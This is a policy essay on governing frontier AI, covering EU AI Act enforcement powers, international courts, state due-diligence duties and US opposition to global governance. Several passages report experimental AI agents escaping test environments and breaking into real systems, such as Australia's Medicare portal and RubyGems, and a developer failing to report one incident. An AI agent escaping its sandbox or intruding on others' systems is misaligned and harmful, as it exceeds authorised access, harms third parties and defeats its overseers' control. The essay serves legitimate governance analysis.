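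Poland had also disputed the primacy of EU law. Three weeks before the fine, its Constitutional Tribunal had ruled that parts of the EU treaties were incompatible with the Polish constitution. In 2020, Germany's constitutional court had refused to follow a Court of Justice judgment. Primacy depends on national courts continuing to accept it, and nearly all of them almost always do.

### The AI Act's powers over model providers

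The AI Act covers any developer (a "provider" in the Act) that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Providers of models with "systemic risk" (roughly, frontier models) have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will.

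Under Article 55, these providers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models against theft and attack. Most large Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

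The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. By May 2026 it had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, but still had no access to the model. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises model providers, now has several compulsory powers.

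Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can start by demanding documents and any other information it needs to check that a provider is complying. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model itself if the answers are not good enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the procedural rules, which took effect on 10 August 2026. An earlier draft allowed the Commission to make a provider switch off its logging during an evaluation, according to comments from the Future of Life Institute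 (2026). Without logs, a developer would find it harder to learn which tests the regulator uses and prepare its models for them.

The strongest measures are in Article 93, which lets the Commission tell a provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €50 billion could owe up to €1.5 billion. The grounds for a fine are breaking the duties, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or ignoring a measure under Article 93. The provider can appeal to the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

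The European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first choice, and says it may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, probably on Monday the 24th. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and Mätzler was closer to the events.

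More than 30 companies had to explain why they had not published summaries of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models were asked different questions, about security, outside testing and how they monitor their models after release. By mid-October it was public that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies asked. According to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office had found them insufficient.

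On 6 November the Commission sent the two companies further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. She told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had been reporting incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture, partly because developers did not always know what their agents were doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Uuk writes that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

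Their replies arrived on 24 November, according to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, from the French technology site KultureGeek. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies before the end of the year or in January 2027. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

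Four months after it gained its powers, the Commission had asked two of the world's leading developers for information and received answers. It had not announced any evaluation of a model under Article 92, any restriction or any fine. That is a cautious start by the standard of the SaferAI letter, but no other foreign regulator could legally require as much of both companies under a law written for frontier models.

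The duty to report incidents has had mixed results. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the hacks before disclosing them publicly in July, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). But OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software package distribution service, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The Commission could not issue fines in May, so the lapse is weak evidence of how OpenAI will behave now that the Commission can.

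The AI Office is also small. In July it had 145 staff, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission was seeking another 38 posts. The November letter pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. More staff would help, but they would need access to computing records and test results that the companies hold.

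### Models outside the Act

The AI Act does not apply to AI that governments or companies supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A model that a developer sells to the public is still covered by the Act even if an army also buys it, but the army's own use of it is exempt. The member states insisted on this exemption because the EU treaties leave national security to them. A global regime that copied it would not cover some of the uses that worry governments most.

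The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. One of its explanatory recitals suggests that a model may not count as being on the market if its developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and nobody's rights are affected. A developer could therefore keep its most capable model to itself, use it to build the next one, and argue that the Act does not apply.

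Commission officials have described the Act's reach in ways that are hard to reconcile. The Commission told Soares that the duties on advanced models last "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large initial training run. But an official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. The official said the Act would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face.

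The Commission's best argument is probably that a provider may already have a duty to manage an experimental agent's risks if the agent comes from the same initial training run as a model on sale in Europe. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat later versions that a provider builds from the same run as part of one model's lifecycle. Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, that the escapes could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research.

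The companies can reply that the Act is product law and that they never put these models on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers on a model before its release. Ordering a company to withdraw a model from the market would also do little if the model was never released. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested requirements that address the cause, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the safety problem.

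### The Brussels effect

Countries outside the EU can benefit from EU rules without signing an agreement. Companies sometimes adopt an EU rule worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in 2012. For instance, Apple put USB-C ports on new iPhones worldwide in 2023, after the EU passed a law requiring them on phones sold there. Other governments may also copy EU laws, sometimes because companies that already follow them want their domestic rivals to have to do the same.

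In Bradford's account, the effect requires a large market, regulators with the expertise to enforce the rules, and the political will to make the rules strict. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily leave, such as consumers, and making a separate version for the EU must be costly or impractical. Apple could easily vary its software by country, so when the EU forced it to allow rival app stores on iPhones in 2024, it allowed them in the EU but not in the United States.

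AI meets the first condition, since few developers would willingly give up the EU market. It meets the second only partly, because the AI Office is small. The political will is uncertain. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 or later, though the delay did not affect its powers over general-purpose models. Consumers cannot move, but a developer can refuse to serve them, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld the licence for some of its Llama models from people and companies in the EU.

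Whether the last condition holds depends on the rule. Training a frontier model costs so much that developers are unlikely to train a separate one for Europe, and weights stolen in Texas would be for the same model that Europeans use. EU rules on training, security and testing before release could therefore protect people everywhere. Developers can easily change labels, content filters and release dates by country, so EU rules on those may have no effect elsewhere.

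It is too early to find much evidence that the EU's AI rules influence companies and governments elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic have safety policies that apply worldwide, but both published the first versions in 2023, before the AI Act became law. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, partly resembles the Act, for example in requiring large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Neither fact shows that companies or governments would follow the EU on a rule that seriously delayed a frontier model.

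The Brussels effect also protects countries that have no vote on EU law. Barbados might get a safer model because of a decision in Brussels, but it could not make the EU adopt a stricter rule or stop it from weakening the existing one.

### What a global regime would lack

The EU could collect fines from Poland because the institutions for doing so already existed, and Poland, like every member state, had accepted the Court of Justice's jurisdiction when it joined. No world court has comparable powers, and the states where the leading AI developers are based would have to agree to create one.

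The Commission could also deduct Poland's fines from the EU money due to it. The EU spends more than €150 billion a year, much of it through its member governments, and Poland receives far more than it pays in. The UN's regular budget is about $3.5 billion a year, and the United States is one of its largest contributors. A global AI body could hardly collect a fine from the US government by withholding payments, because it would not be making any. It would need to be able to withhold something else that the United States wanted, such as access to a market.

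The EU controls a market because its members gave up separate trade policies and share one customs border, so a company that loses access to that market is shut out of 27 countries at once. A global regime would have no such border. Its members could agree to exclude a developer, but each would have to enforce the exclusion itself and would be tempted to make exceptions for software that its businesses needed.

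The EU's members agreed to share power before they had a particular technology to regulate. Six countries pooled control of coal and steel in 1951, largely to prevent another war, and formed a common market in 1957. Governments accept losing some votes because membership benefits them greatly in other ways. An AI treaty would cover only one subject, so a state that disliked one important decision might have little reason to stay.

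There is some evidence that the legal design can work without such a union if its scope is narrow. The court of the Andean Community, whose members are Bolivia, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru, was modelled on the Court of Justice and opened in 1984. Legal scholars Karen Alter and Laurence Helfer found that it became effective mostly in intellectual property, where specialised national agencies took its rulings seriously and companies had reason to bring cases. AI regulators might support an international court in a similar way. But the Andean court rules on patents and trademarks in four countries of fairly similar power, which is much easier than restraining the United States or China.

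The easiest parts of the EU's system to copy are in the AI Act. A group of countries with large markets could adopt the same powers to request information, evaluate models and set fines based on turnover, and could exclude from their markets any developer that refused to cooperate. They could begin without direct effect or a common court, since each country could use its own regulator and judges.

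### If the portal had been in Portugal

If the agent had broken into a health statistics portal in Portugal in June 2026 instead of Australia's Medicare portal, the Portuguese authorities would probably have missed it too, and nobody at OpenAI would have known before August.

OpenAI would then have had a deadline, because the code of practice it signed requires a developer to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI's security team had written up the Medicare breach by 12 August, so the report would have been due by about 17 August, more than three weeks before Australia got its email. OpenAI might have argued that copying files from a statistics site was not serious enough to count. It might also have failed to report, as it did over RubyGems, but by August the Commission could have fined it for that.

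The AI Office could then have demanded the agent's logs under Article 91. If OpenAI's reply to a formal EU request had contained the same mistake about the credentials as its email to Australia, the company could have faced a fine under Article 101.

OpenAI could have objected that the model was experimental and never meant for release. A public statistics portal is also less obviously part of the EU market than Hugging Face is, so the Commission official's criterion might not have helped. But the Act's exemption for research does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The agent that entered the Medicare portal was researching a question on live government websites, which looks much like such a test. However, the Act defines such testing as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI could have said that its training task did not do that. If the Commission had fined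 the company anyway, OpenAI could have appealed, and the EU courts would have had to decide whether the exemption covers an agent that breaks into a real server.

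## The case for international courts

Portugal could let judges settle that argument, and their ruling would bind OpenAI. Australia could sue the company in an Australian or American court, but no court with authority over both governments can decide whether the United States should have prevented the intrusion. Supporters of international courts want such a court.

The main attraction of international courts is that they treat small and powerful states as equals. A small state can win if the court has jurisdiction and its legal argument is good, whereas in the UN Security Council it needs the votes of other states and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in 1984 for mining its harbours and supporting an armed rebellion. Two years later the judges decided most of the case in Nicaragua's favour.

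Courts also cope fairly well with technology that changes quickly. A regulator has to write a rule about test environments before anything goes wrong and rewrite it when developers change their methods, while a judge can apply a general standard, such as reasonable care, to whatever happened. A judge can also award damages, and a developer or government that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it.

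Who should pay is still an open question. At Bridgetown, Mottley said it should be the laboratory whose agent did the harm. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that she wanted the right to switch off a model to be a condition of buying it. A contract could give Barbados that right over a model it had bought, but nobody had bought the model behind the agent in the Medicare portal.

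Business leaders disagreed about liability at a conference in New York in December, as *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026) reports. Steve Cahillane, chief executive of the food company Kraft Heinz, wanted developers to take much more responsibility. Amin Vahdat, Google's infrastructure chief, compared the problem to asking whether computer manufacturers should answer for harm done with their machines. His comparison fits cases where a criminal misuses a model better than cases where a developer's own agent breaks into a website during training.

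### Four courts and who can use them

In *Legalized Dispute Resolution*, Keohane, Moravcsik and Slaughter distinguished interstate courts, where governments decide which cases to bring, from transnational courts, where individuals and companies can bring cases too. The four best-known designs differ in who can bring a case and in what happens when one succeeds.

| Court | Who brings a case | Against whom | What can follow |
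|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | A state | Another state that has consented | A binding judgment, sometimes with compensation |
| International Criminal Court | The prosecutor | An individual | Prison, and sometimes reparations for victims |
| European Court of Human Rights | A person, company or group, or a member state | A member state | A binding judgment, often with modest compensation |
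| World Trade Organization (WTO) | A member government | Another member government | A ruling, then permission to retaliate if the loser does not comply |

Article 36 of the ICJ's Statute gives states three main ways to consent to the Court's jurisdiction. Two states can agree to bring it a particular dispute. States can also join a treaty with a compromissory clause, which sends disputes about that treaty to the Court. Finally, a state can make a standing declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction in legal disputes with any other state that has done the same. About 75 states have such declarations, including Australia, Barbados and the United Kingdom. The United States withdrew its declaration while Nicaragua's case against it was under way, and China has none.

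The need for consent blocked most of the cases that the Marshall Islands tried to bring at the International Court of Justice in 2014, when it accused all nine nuclear-armed states of failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had standing declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction, and the other six states did not consent. The Court then dismissed the three remaining cases because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided it.

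UN bodies can also ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on a legal question without any state's consent. The opinion is not binding, but governments and other courts take it seriously.

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which has roughly 120 member states, could try a developer's chief executive but not the company. Prosecutors normally have to prove intent and knowledge. An executive who supplied a model to help a militia plan a massacre might face charges, but one who carelessly let an AI agent escape would not. The ICC does not take a case that a national court is genuinely dealing with.

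Applicants to the European Court of Human Rights must first try their national courts, and then have four months to apply. The Court can hold a government responsible for failing to protect people from harm by others. In *I v. Finland* (2008), a nurse with HIV suspected that colleagues at the public hospital where she worked had read her medical records. The hospital could not establish who had opened them, and the Court ruled that Finland had failed to protect her privacy. If an AI agent took patient records from a badly secured European hospital, the patients might win a similar case, but against their own government. Neither Australia nor the United States belongs to the Court.

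A government that joins the WTO accepts compulsory dispute settlement. If it loses a case and does not change its policy, the winner may suspend trade concessions equal in value to its losses. Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, won a case in 2005 over American restrictions on online gambling. Arbitrators valued its losses at $21 million a year, and in 2013 WTO members authorised it to recover that sum by suspending protection for American intellectual property. A losing government can now stall a case by appealing, because the United States has blocked appointments to the appeals body.

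WTO law covers what governments do to trade, so it would not help a country hacked by a foreign agent. The United States might even use it against AI regulation. If countries banned goods from a jurisdiction with weak AI rules, as Trager and colleagues proposed, the United States could complain of discrimination, and those countries would have to rely on exceptions for security or public safety. An AI treaty would need to settle that conflict in advance.

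### Do independent judges get better results?

In *Toward a Theory of Effective Supranational Adjudication*, Helfer and Slaughter (1997) asked whether the rest of the world could copy Europe's courts. They called a court effective if it could compel or persuade governments to comply with its judgments. They found that the EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights had better records in cases brought by private parties than in disputes between states.

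Their explanation is that a state is made up of many actors. A private claimant keeps pressing for compliance, and national judges, agencies and legislators may want to follow a judgment that the prime minister dislikes. In Europe, these people came to deal directly with the international judges and were partly protected from political interference.

Helfer and Slaughter then drew up a checklist of 13 factors. Governments control some of them, such as who the judges are, what legal force the treaty has and whether the court can find facts for itself. Judges control others, including the quality of their reasoning and how gradually they extend the law. The rest are mostly beyond anyone's control, such as whether member states have independent courts and similar political cultures. Helfer and Slaughter presented the list as a starting point and did not test it systematically.

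An AI court would meet some of the criteria on this list better than others. The United States has strong domestic courts, which would help, but its political system is very different from China's, and the facts about a training run are in the developer's records. A court with no power to get those records would have to trust the developer's account, as Australia did.

In *A Theory of International Adjudication*, Posner and Yoo (2004) came to nearly the opposite conclusion, which they developed in a journal article the next year. They argued that the effective tribunals are "dependent" ones, which governments set up for a particular dispute and staff with judges they can control, for instance by refusing to reappoint them. Independent judges may pursue their own ideas of justice, and governments that dislike the results will ignore the court or stop using it.

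Helfer and Slaughter (2005), in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, replied that governments choose independent judges to make their own promises more believable. Governments also keep considerable control by limiting a court's powers in the treaty, selecting its judges, and responding politically to decisions they dislike. In their view, states usually want independence with these limits.

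The evidence does not settle the dispute. Alter wrote in *Do International Courts Enhance Compliance with International Law?* that "we know surprisingly little" about the connection between courts and compliance. Helfer himself later became more cautious about copying Europe. The introduction to Pollack and Shapiro's *Do the Lessons of EU Legal Integration "Travel"?* summarises his warning that giving private parties enforceable treaty rights outside Europe could cause a backlash against the treaty.

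Posner and Yoo are probably right that the United States would most readily accept a tribunal for one dispute with an American among its judges. But the United States would have to consent to such a tribunal after the harm had happened. Australia, a close ally, might get that consent, but Barbados would have little to offer in return for it. Small states therefore need a court whose jurisdiction powerful states have accepted in advance.

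### Due diligence, from a smelter to the climate

The best-known case about cross-border harm was decided by a tribunal of the kind Posner and Yoo prefer. A private company ran a lead and zinc smelter at Trail in British Columbia, a few miles north of the United States, and its sulphur fumes damaged farms and forests in Washington state. In 1935 Canada and the United States agreed to send the dispute to a tribunal made up of an American, a Canadian and a Belgian chairman.

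The tribunal awarded the United States $78,000 in 1938, on top of $350,000 that Canada had already agreed to pay for earlier damage. In its final decision, in 1941, the tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct, although Canada did not run the company, and declared that "no State has the right to use or permit the use of its territory" to cause serious injury by fumes in another. It also limited the smelter's emissions and required the company to monitor the weather and its smoke.

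The ICJ stated a broader rule in the Corfu Channel case, that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but in 1949 the Court held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. The Court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the area and Britain could not investigate there freely. A country that needs logs from a foreign data centre has much the same problem.

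In July 2025 the ICJ applied these principles to climate change in an advisory opinion (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). The General Assembly had asked what states must do about greenhouse gases and what follows if they fail. A record number of states and organisations took part, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025).

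The Court confirmed that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment. The duty applies as soon as there is a risk of such harm, so a state can breach it before any damage occurs. The more likely and serious the harm, the more a state must do. It must have laws, procedures and a way to enforce them, and it must monitor whether they work. What counts as due diligence also depends on the state's resources, current scientific knowledge and international standards, including non-binding ones.

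The part of the opinion most useful for AI is about companies. The Court said that a state has a duty to regulate private actors and that failing to do so is the state's own conduct, so nobody has to show that a company acted for the government. The Court was replying to some governments' argument that a state is not responsible for what private emitters do. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* points out that the judges found a similar duty in the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty.

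A state can breach its duty without causing harm, but another state seeking compensation must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its own loss.

### Australia against the United States

If Australia used this law to bring a claim over the Medicare portal, its simplest argument would be that OpenAI's act was an act of the United States. That argument would almost certainly fail. A state is responsible for its own officials and for people acting on its instructions or under its direction or control. In Nicaragua's case, the ICJ refused to attribute the rebels' conduct in general to the United States, although the US government had armed, trained and paid them. Nothing suggests that the US government had any part in OpenAI's training run.

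A government can also adopt a private act as its own. In 1979 militants occupied the US embassy in Tehran. The ICJ held that Iran was at first responsible only for failing to protect the embassy, but that the occupation became an act of the state once Iran's leaders had approved it and decided to continue it. The US government has not adopted OpenAI's actions in this way.

Australia would therefore do better to argue that the United States failed to regulate OpenAI. It would first have to persuade judges that the duty of prevention covers computer networks as well as the environment. The Corfu Channel rule is general enough to cover both, but governments disagree about applying it online. Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary duty of due diligence in cyberspace. Australia's published position is more favourable, but it expects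 states to act when they are aware of the harmful activity. Even OpenAI did not know about this intrusion until about eight weeks later.

Australia could reply that due diligence includes looking for risks. In the climate opinion, the Court required states to seek out the scientific information they need and to consider how small harms add up. The United States would answer that this harm was not significant and would quote Marles, who had called the impact relatively minor. Australia's better argument would be that releasing experimental agents onto the internet is dangerous, and that the Medicare portal incident was a mild example of that danger.

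If the duty existed, the next question would be whether the United States had breached it. In July 2026 the legal researcher Jianyun Huang wrote in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* that the country had a patchwork of AI rules and no prospect of a federal framework. The United States could reply that unauthorised access to computers is already a federal crime, and that California requires large developers to report serious safety incidents. It could add that no international standard in June 2026 set out how governments should supervise a training run.

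That defence weakens with time. Under the climate opinion, due diligence becomes more demanding as knowledge improves, and every government has known since July that agents can escape and break into other systems. A claim about an intrusion in 2027 would be considerably stronger than one about an intrusion in June 2026.

Compensation would be small and hard to win. Australia might recover the cost of investigating and repairing the portal if it could show that proper American supervision would have prevented the intrusion. The portal's vulnerability would probably reduce the award.

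However, no international court would have jurisdiction over any of this. Australia has a standing declaration accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction, but the United States does not. The ICC has no crime to try, neither country is a member of the human rights court, and the WTO has no trade measure to examine. Both countries belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, but its dispute clause sends a case to the ICJ or to binding arbitration only if both sides agree. The United States could agree to a special tribunal, as it did over the smelter, but in that case it was seeking compensation.

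### The clauses that would mend the claim

An AI treaty needs a compromissory clause, which could be as short as "Any party may submit a dispute about this treaty to the International Court of Justice." The clause should allow no opt-out. The 1992 climate convention mentions the ICJ, but a state accepts compulsory jurisdiction only by making a separate declaration, and hardly any have done so. The United States used a compromissory clause to sue Iran over the seizure of its embassy in Tehran, but withdrew from the protocol containing that clause in 2005, after losing a case to Mexico. An AI treaty could require a long notice period for leaving and keep the Court's jurisdiction over incidents that happened before a state left.

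A court also needs a clear rule to apply. The treaty could require each government to make developers monitor their agents during training and report intrusions within 48 hours. Australia would then not have to argue about whether customary international law covers computer networks.

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for national activities in space, including those of private companies. The 1972 Liability Convention requires a state that launches an object to pay for any damage it causes on the ground, even if the state was not at fault. When the nuclear-powered Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million under the two treaties and other principles of law. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981 without admitting liability.

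With a similar clause for AI, Australia would have to prove only that the agent came from a US developer and caused the damage. The US government could pass the cost on, as it does with rockets by requiring private launch companies to carry insurance. But it accepted the space treaties when governments launched nearly everything. It would be far more reluctant to take on liability for several AI companies whose agents can reach any computer on the internet, and would probably demand a limit on how much it could owe.

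### A tribunal for AI claims

Courts get little attention in some of the literature on AI institutions. In *AI Global Governance*, Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024) reviewed 17 possible models from a UN advisory body's report and academic proposals. The models included WTO dispute settlement and the UN's human rights committees, but not the ICJ, the ICC or the European Court of Human Rights. Huang proposes a world AI organisation with binding safety standards and some way of resolving disputes, but he does not design a tribunal or say who could bring a case.

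A claims commission may be a better model than a permanent court if an AI system harms many people at once. After Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, the Security Council created a commission that awarded about $52 billion to some 1.5 million claimants, including people, companies and governments. It took the money from Iraq's oil revenue and made the last payment in 2022. For the smallest claims, it used standard amounts and computer matching instead of individual hearings. Iraq could not refuse to pay because it had just lost a war. A commission for AI might not be able to force payment, so it would need its funds in advance, perhaps from a levy on developers.

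Disputes over AI could also go to arbitration. Born, an arbitration lawyer, describes a second generation of international tribunals, which handle mainly commercial, investment and trade disputes. Companies can be parties to cases before some of these tribunals, and under a 1958 convention national courts in more than 170 countries enforce commercial arbitration awards, with limited exceptions. Governments could require developers to consent to arbitration before selling their models, and could let foreign victims bring claims even if they were never customers.

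### What the General Assembly could ask now

The General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on what states must do to prevent frontier AI developers in their territory from harming other countries. This would require neither a new treaty nor American consent, and no member could veto the request. Pacific law students started the campaign for the climate opinion in 2019, and Vanuatu, a country of about 300,000 people, led it. If the court extended due diligence to AI, every later claimant, including those in national courts, would have a much firmer starting point.

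The International Court of Justice would take a while to give an advisory opinion on AI. Its climate opinion came almost 28 months after the request, which is longer than most leading AI models remain among the most capable. The judges might also leave the hardest point open. In the Court's 1996 opinion on whether using nuclear weapons could ever be lawful, they split seven to seven on the central paragraph. The president's casting vote broke the tie in favor of a statement that the Court could not decide whether their use would be lawful for a state whose survival was at stake.

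## The case for national rules and agreements among a few states

The United States would probably oppose asking the Court for an opinion, because its government rejects global governance of AI altogether. Other doubters accept that AI needs international rules but don't expect a single institution to make them. They would rather strengthen the many bodies that already work on AI.

### Why the United States says no

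Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The US had already taken this position at the Security Council in September 2025, the day before the UN launched its Global Dialogue, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

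Kratsios argued first from sovereignty, saying that AI governance has to suit the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local". He thought an international effort would either be merely symbolic or take self-determination away from the countries that joined it. Voters can remove a government whose AI rules they dislike, but they cannot remove an international agency.

He also argued that focusing on speculative risks holds back innovation, protects the companies that already dominate the market, and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he said the world left largely unused for decades. The speech was partly a sales pitch, since he went on to offer other countries American AI systems and help paying for them. By his count, more than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United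 States, so global rules would affect a large export business.

His third objection was to central control. He said risk-focused policies become excuses for bureaucracy and increase the danger that AI will be used for "tyrannical control".

Kratsios made much the same case to the Security Council on 23 September. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He told the Council that the US government was already working with developers on testing, coordinating fixes for software vulnerabilities, and clarifying how existing criminal law applies. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* also quotes him as saying, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He wanted the UN to help countries build their own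 expertise by sharing best practices.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 openly accused rival states of using international bodies against the United States, which neither speech did. The plan has a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, and it complains that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The complaint has some basis, given China's leading role in the ITU's work on AI testing. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that AI was a race with China that the United States was winning "by a lot". A government that sees AI as a race will suspect that any common rule would slow it down more than its rival.

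The United States has signed some international texts on AI. According to Brookings, it endorsed the Delhi Declaration at the February summit, along with China, the EU and all the other G7 countries, although it had refused to sign the equivalent statement in Paris a year earlier. At the same summit, India signed the Pax Silica Declaration, a US-led statement on securing the supply chain for AI chips, according to Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026*. Neither text gives an institution authority over the US government.

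Few other governments defend this position. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the views of even the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN. China risks little by supporting such oversight, however, because it could veto any Security Council order it disliked.

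The best argument for national rules, which Kratsios did not make, is that most of the leading developers are American, so a single US law could do more than a treaty with 150 members. If Congress had required developers to monitor agents during training, OpenAI would have broken American law in June 2026 by failing to do so, and American officials could have inspected its records without asking any other country. But Trump has argued that the United States needs no new AI-specific regulation. His administration wants each country to rely on national rules, yet the United States, whose rules would matter most, has hardly any at the federal level.

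### Could a global body become too powerful?

The economist Bryan Caplan gave a more careful academic version of Kratsios's warning about tyranny in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He argued that a dictatorship would be more likely to last under a world government, because its subjects would have no freer country to flee to or compare with their own.

A strong AI agency would still be far from a world government, but it might have the right to examine every leading developer's systems and stop a training run. A state or faction that controlled the agency could use those rights to hold back its rivals' models while its own developers continued their work. The agency would also collect information about the most dangerous models in one place, making it a target for spies.

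Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, worried more that companies would gain so much influence over an AI agency that it would serve them, a problem known as regulatory capture. They thought such an agency would be more open to capture than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), because large technology companies have so much money at stake in the rules. As evidence, they said that these companies had already drawn attention away from the harms their products were causing and towards speculative ones, and had framed Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit that way. This example is weaker now that AI agents have escaped from tests and broken into real systems, which makes such harms less speculative. But companies still have a commercial incentive to influence a regulator, and it would have to hire many of its experts from AI developers.

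Power can also become concentrated without a global body. According to Xinhua, Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that concentration of power was one of three threats that required international cooperation, along with catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Hürriyet Daily News reported that the developers' chief executives also warned that AI could leave power in too few hands. A few companies and two governments already make most of the important decisions about frontier models.

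The strength of the objection therefore depends on what the body can do. It is serious against an agency that licenses training runs or builds models itself, but much weaker against an office that collects incident reports or the certifying body that Trager and colleagues proposed.

### A patchwork instead of an agency

In 2023 three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed a body like the IAEA for superintelligence, and Guterres supported the idea. Less than a year later, Klein and Patrick (2024) wrote in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* that the search for a single institution had faded. They expected a regime complex, which they define as "a collage of overlapping multilateral arrangements." Its institutions have different members and purposes, and none has authority over the others.

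Climate policy works this way. It has a UN convention, a scientific panel, a fund for poorer countries, meetings of the largest economies, and networks of cities and companies. Klein and Patrick, who wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, gave three reasons why AI would suit a similar arrangement:

- AI raises several problems at once, such as understanding the science, widening access and limiting military uses, and different institutions can work on each.
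- Membership can vary with the problem. Some subjects need nearly every country, some need only the few that have the technology, and others need companies at the table too.
- Governments can begin with declarations and shared norms while a treaty is still years away, and revise them as the technology changes.

Klein and Patrick acknowledged the disadvantages of having nobody in charge. Institutions duplicate each other's work or leave gaps, and it is hard to hold a government to account. A country that dislikes one forum can also turn to another or found its own. Klein and Patrick considered cyberspace a warning, because disagreement among the major powers had left its governance extremely fragmented.

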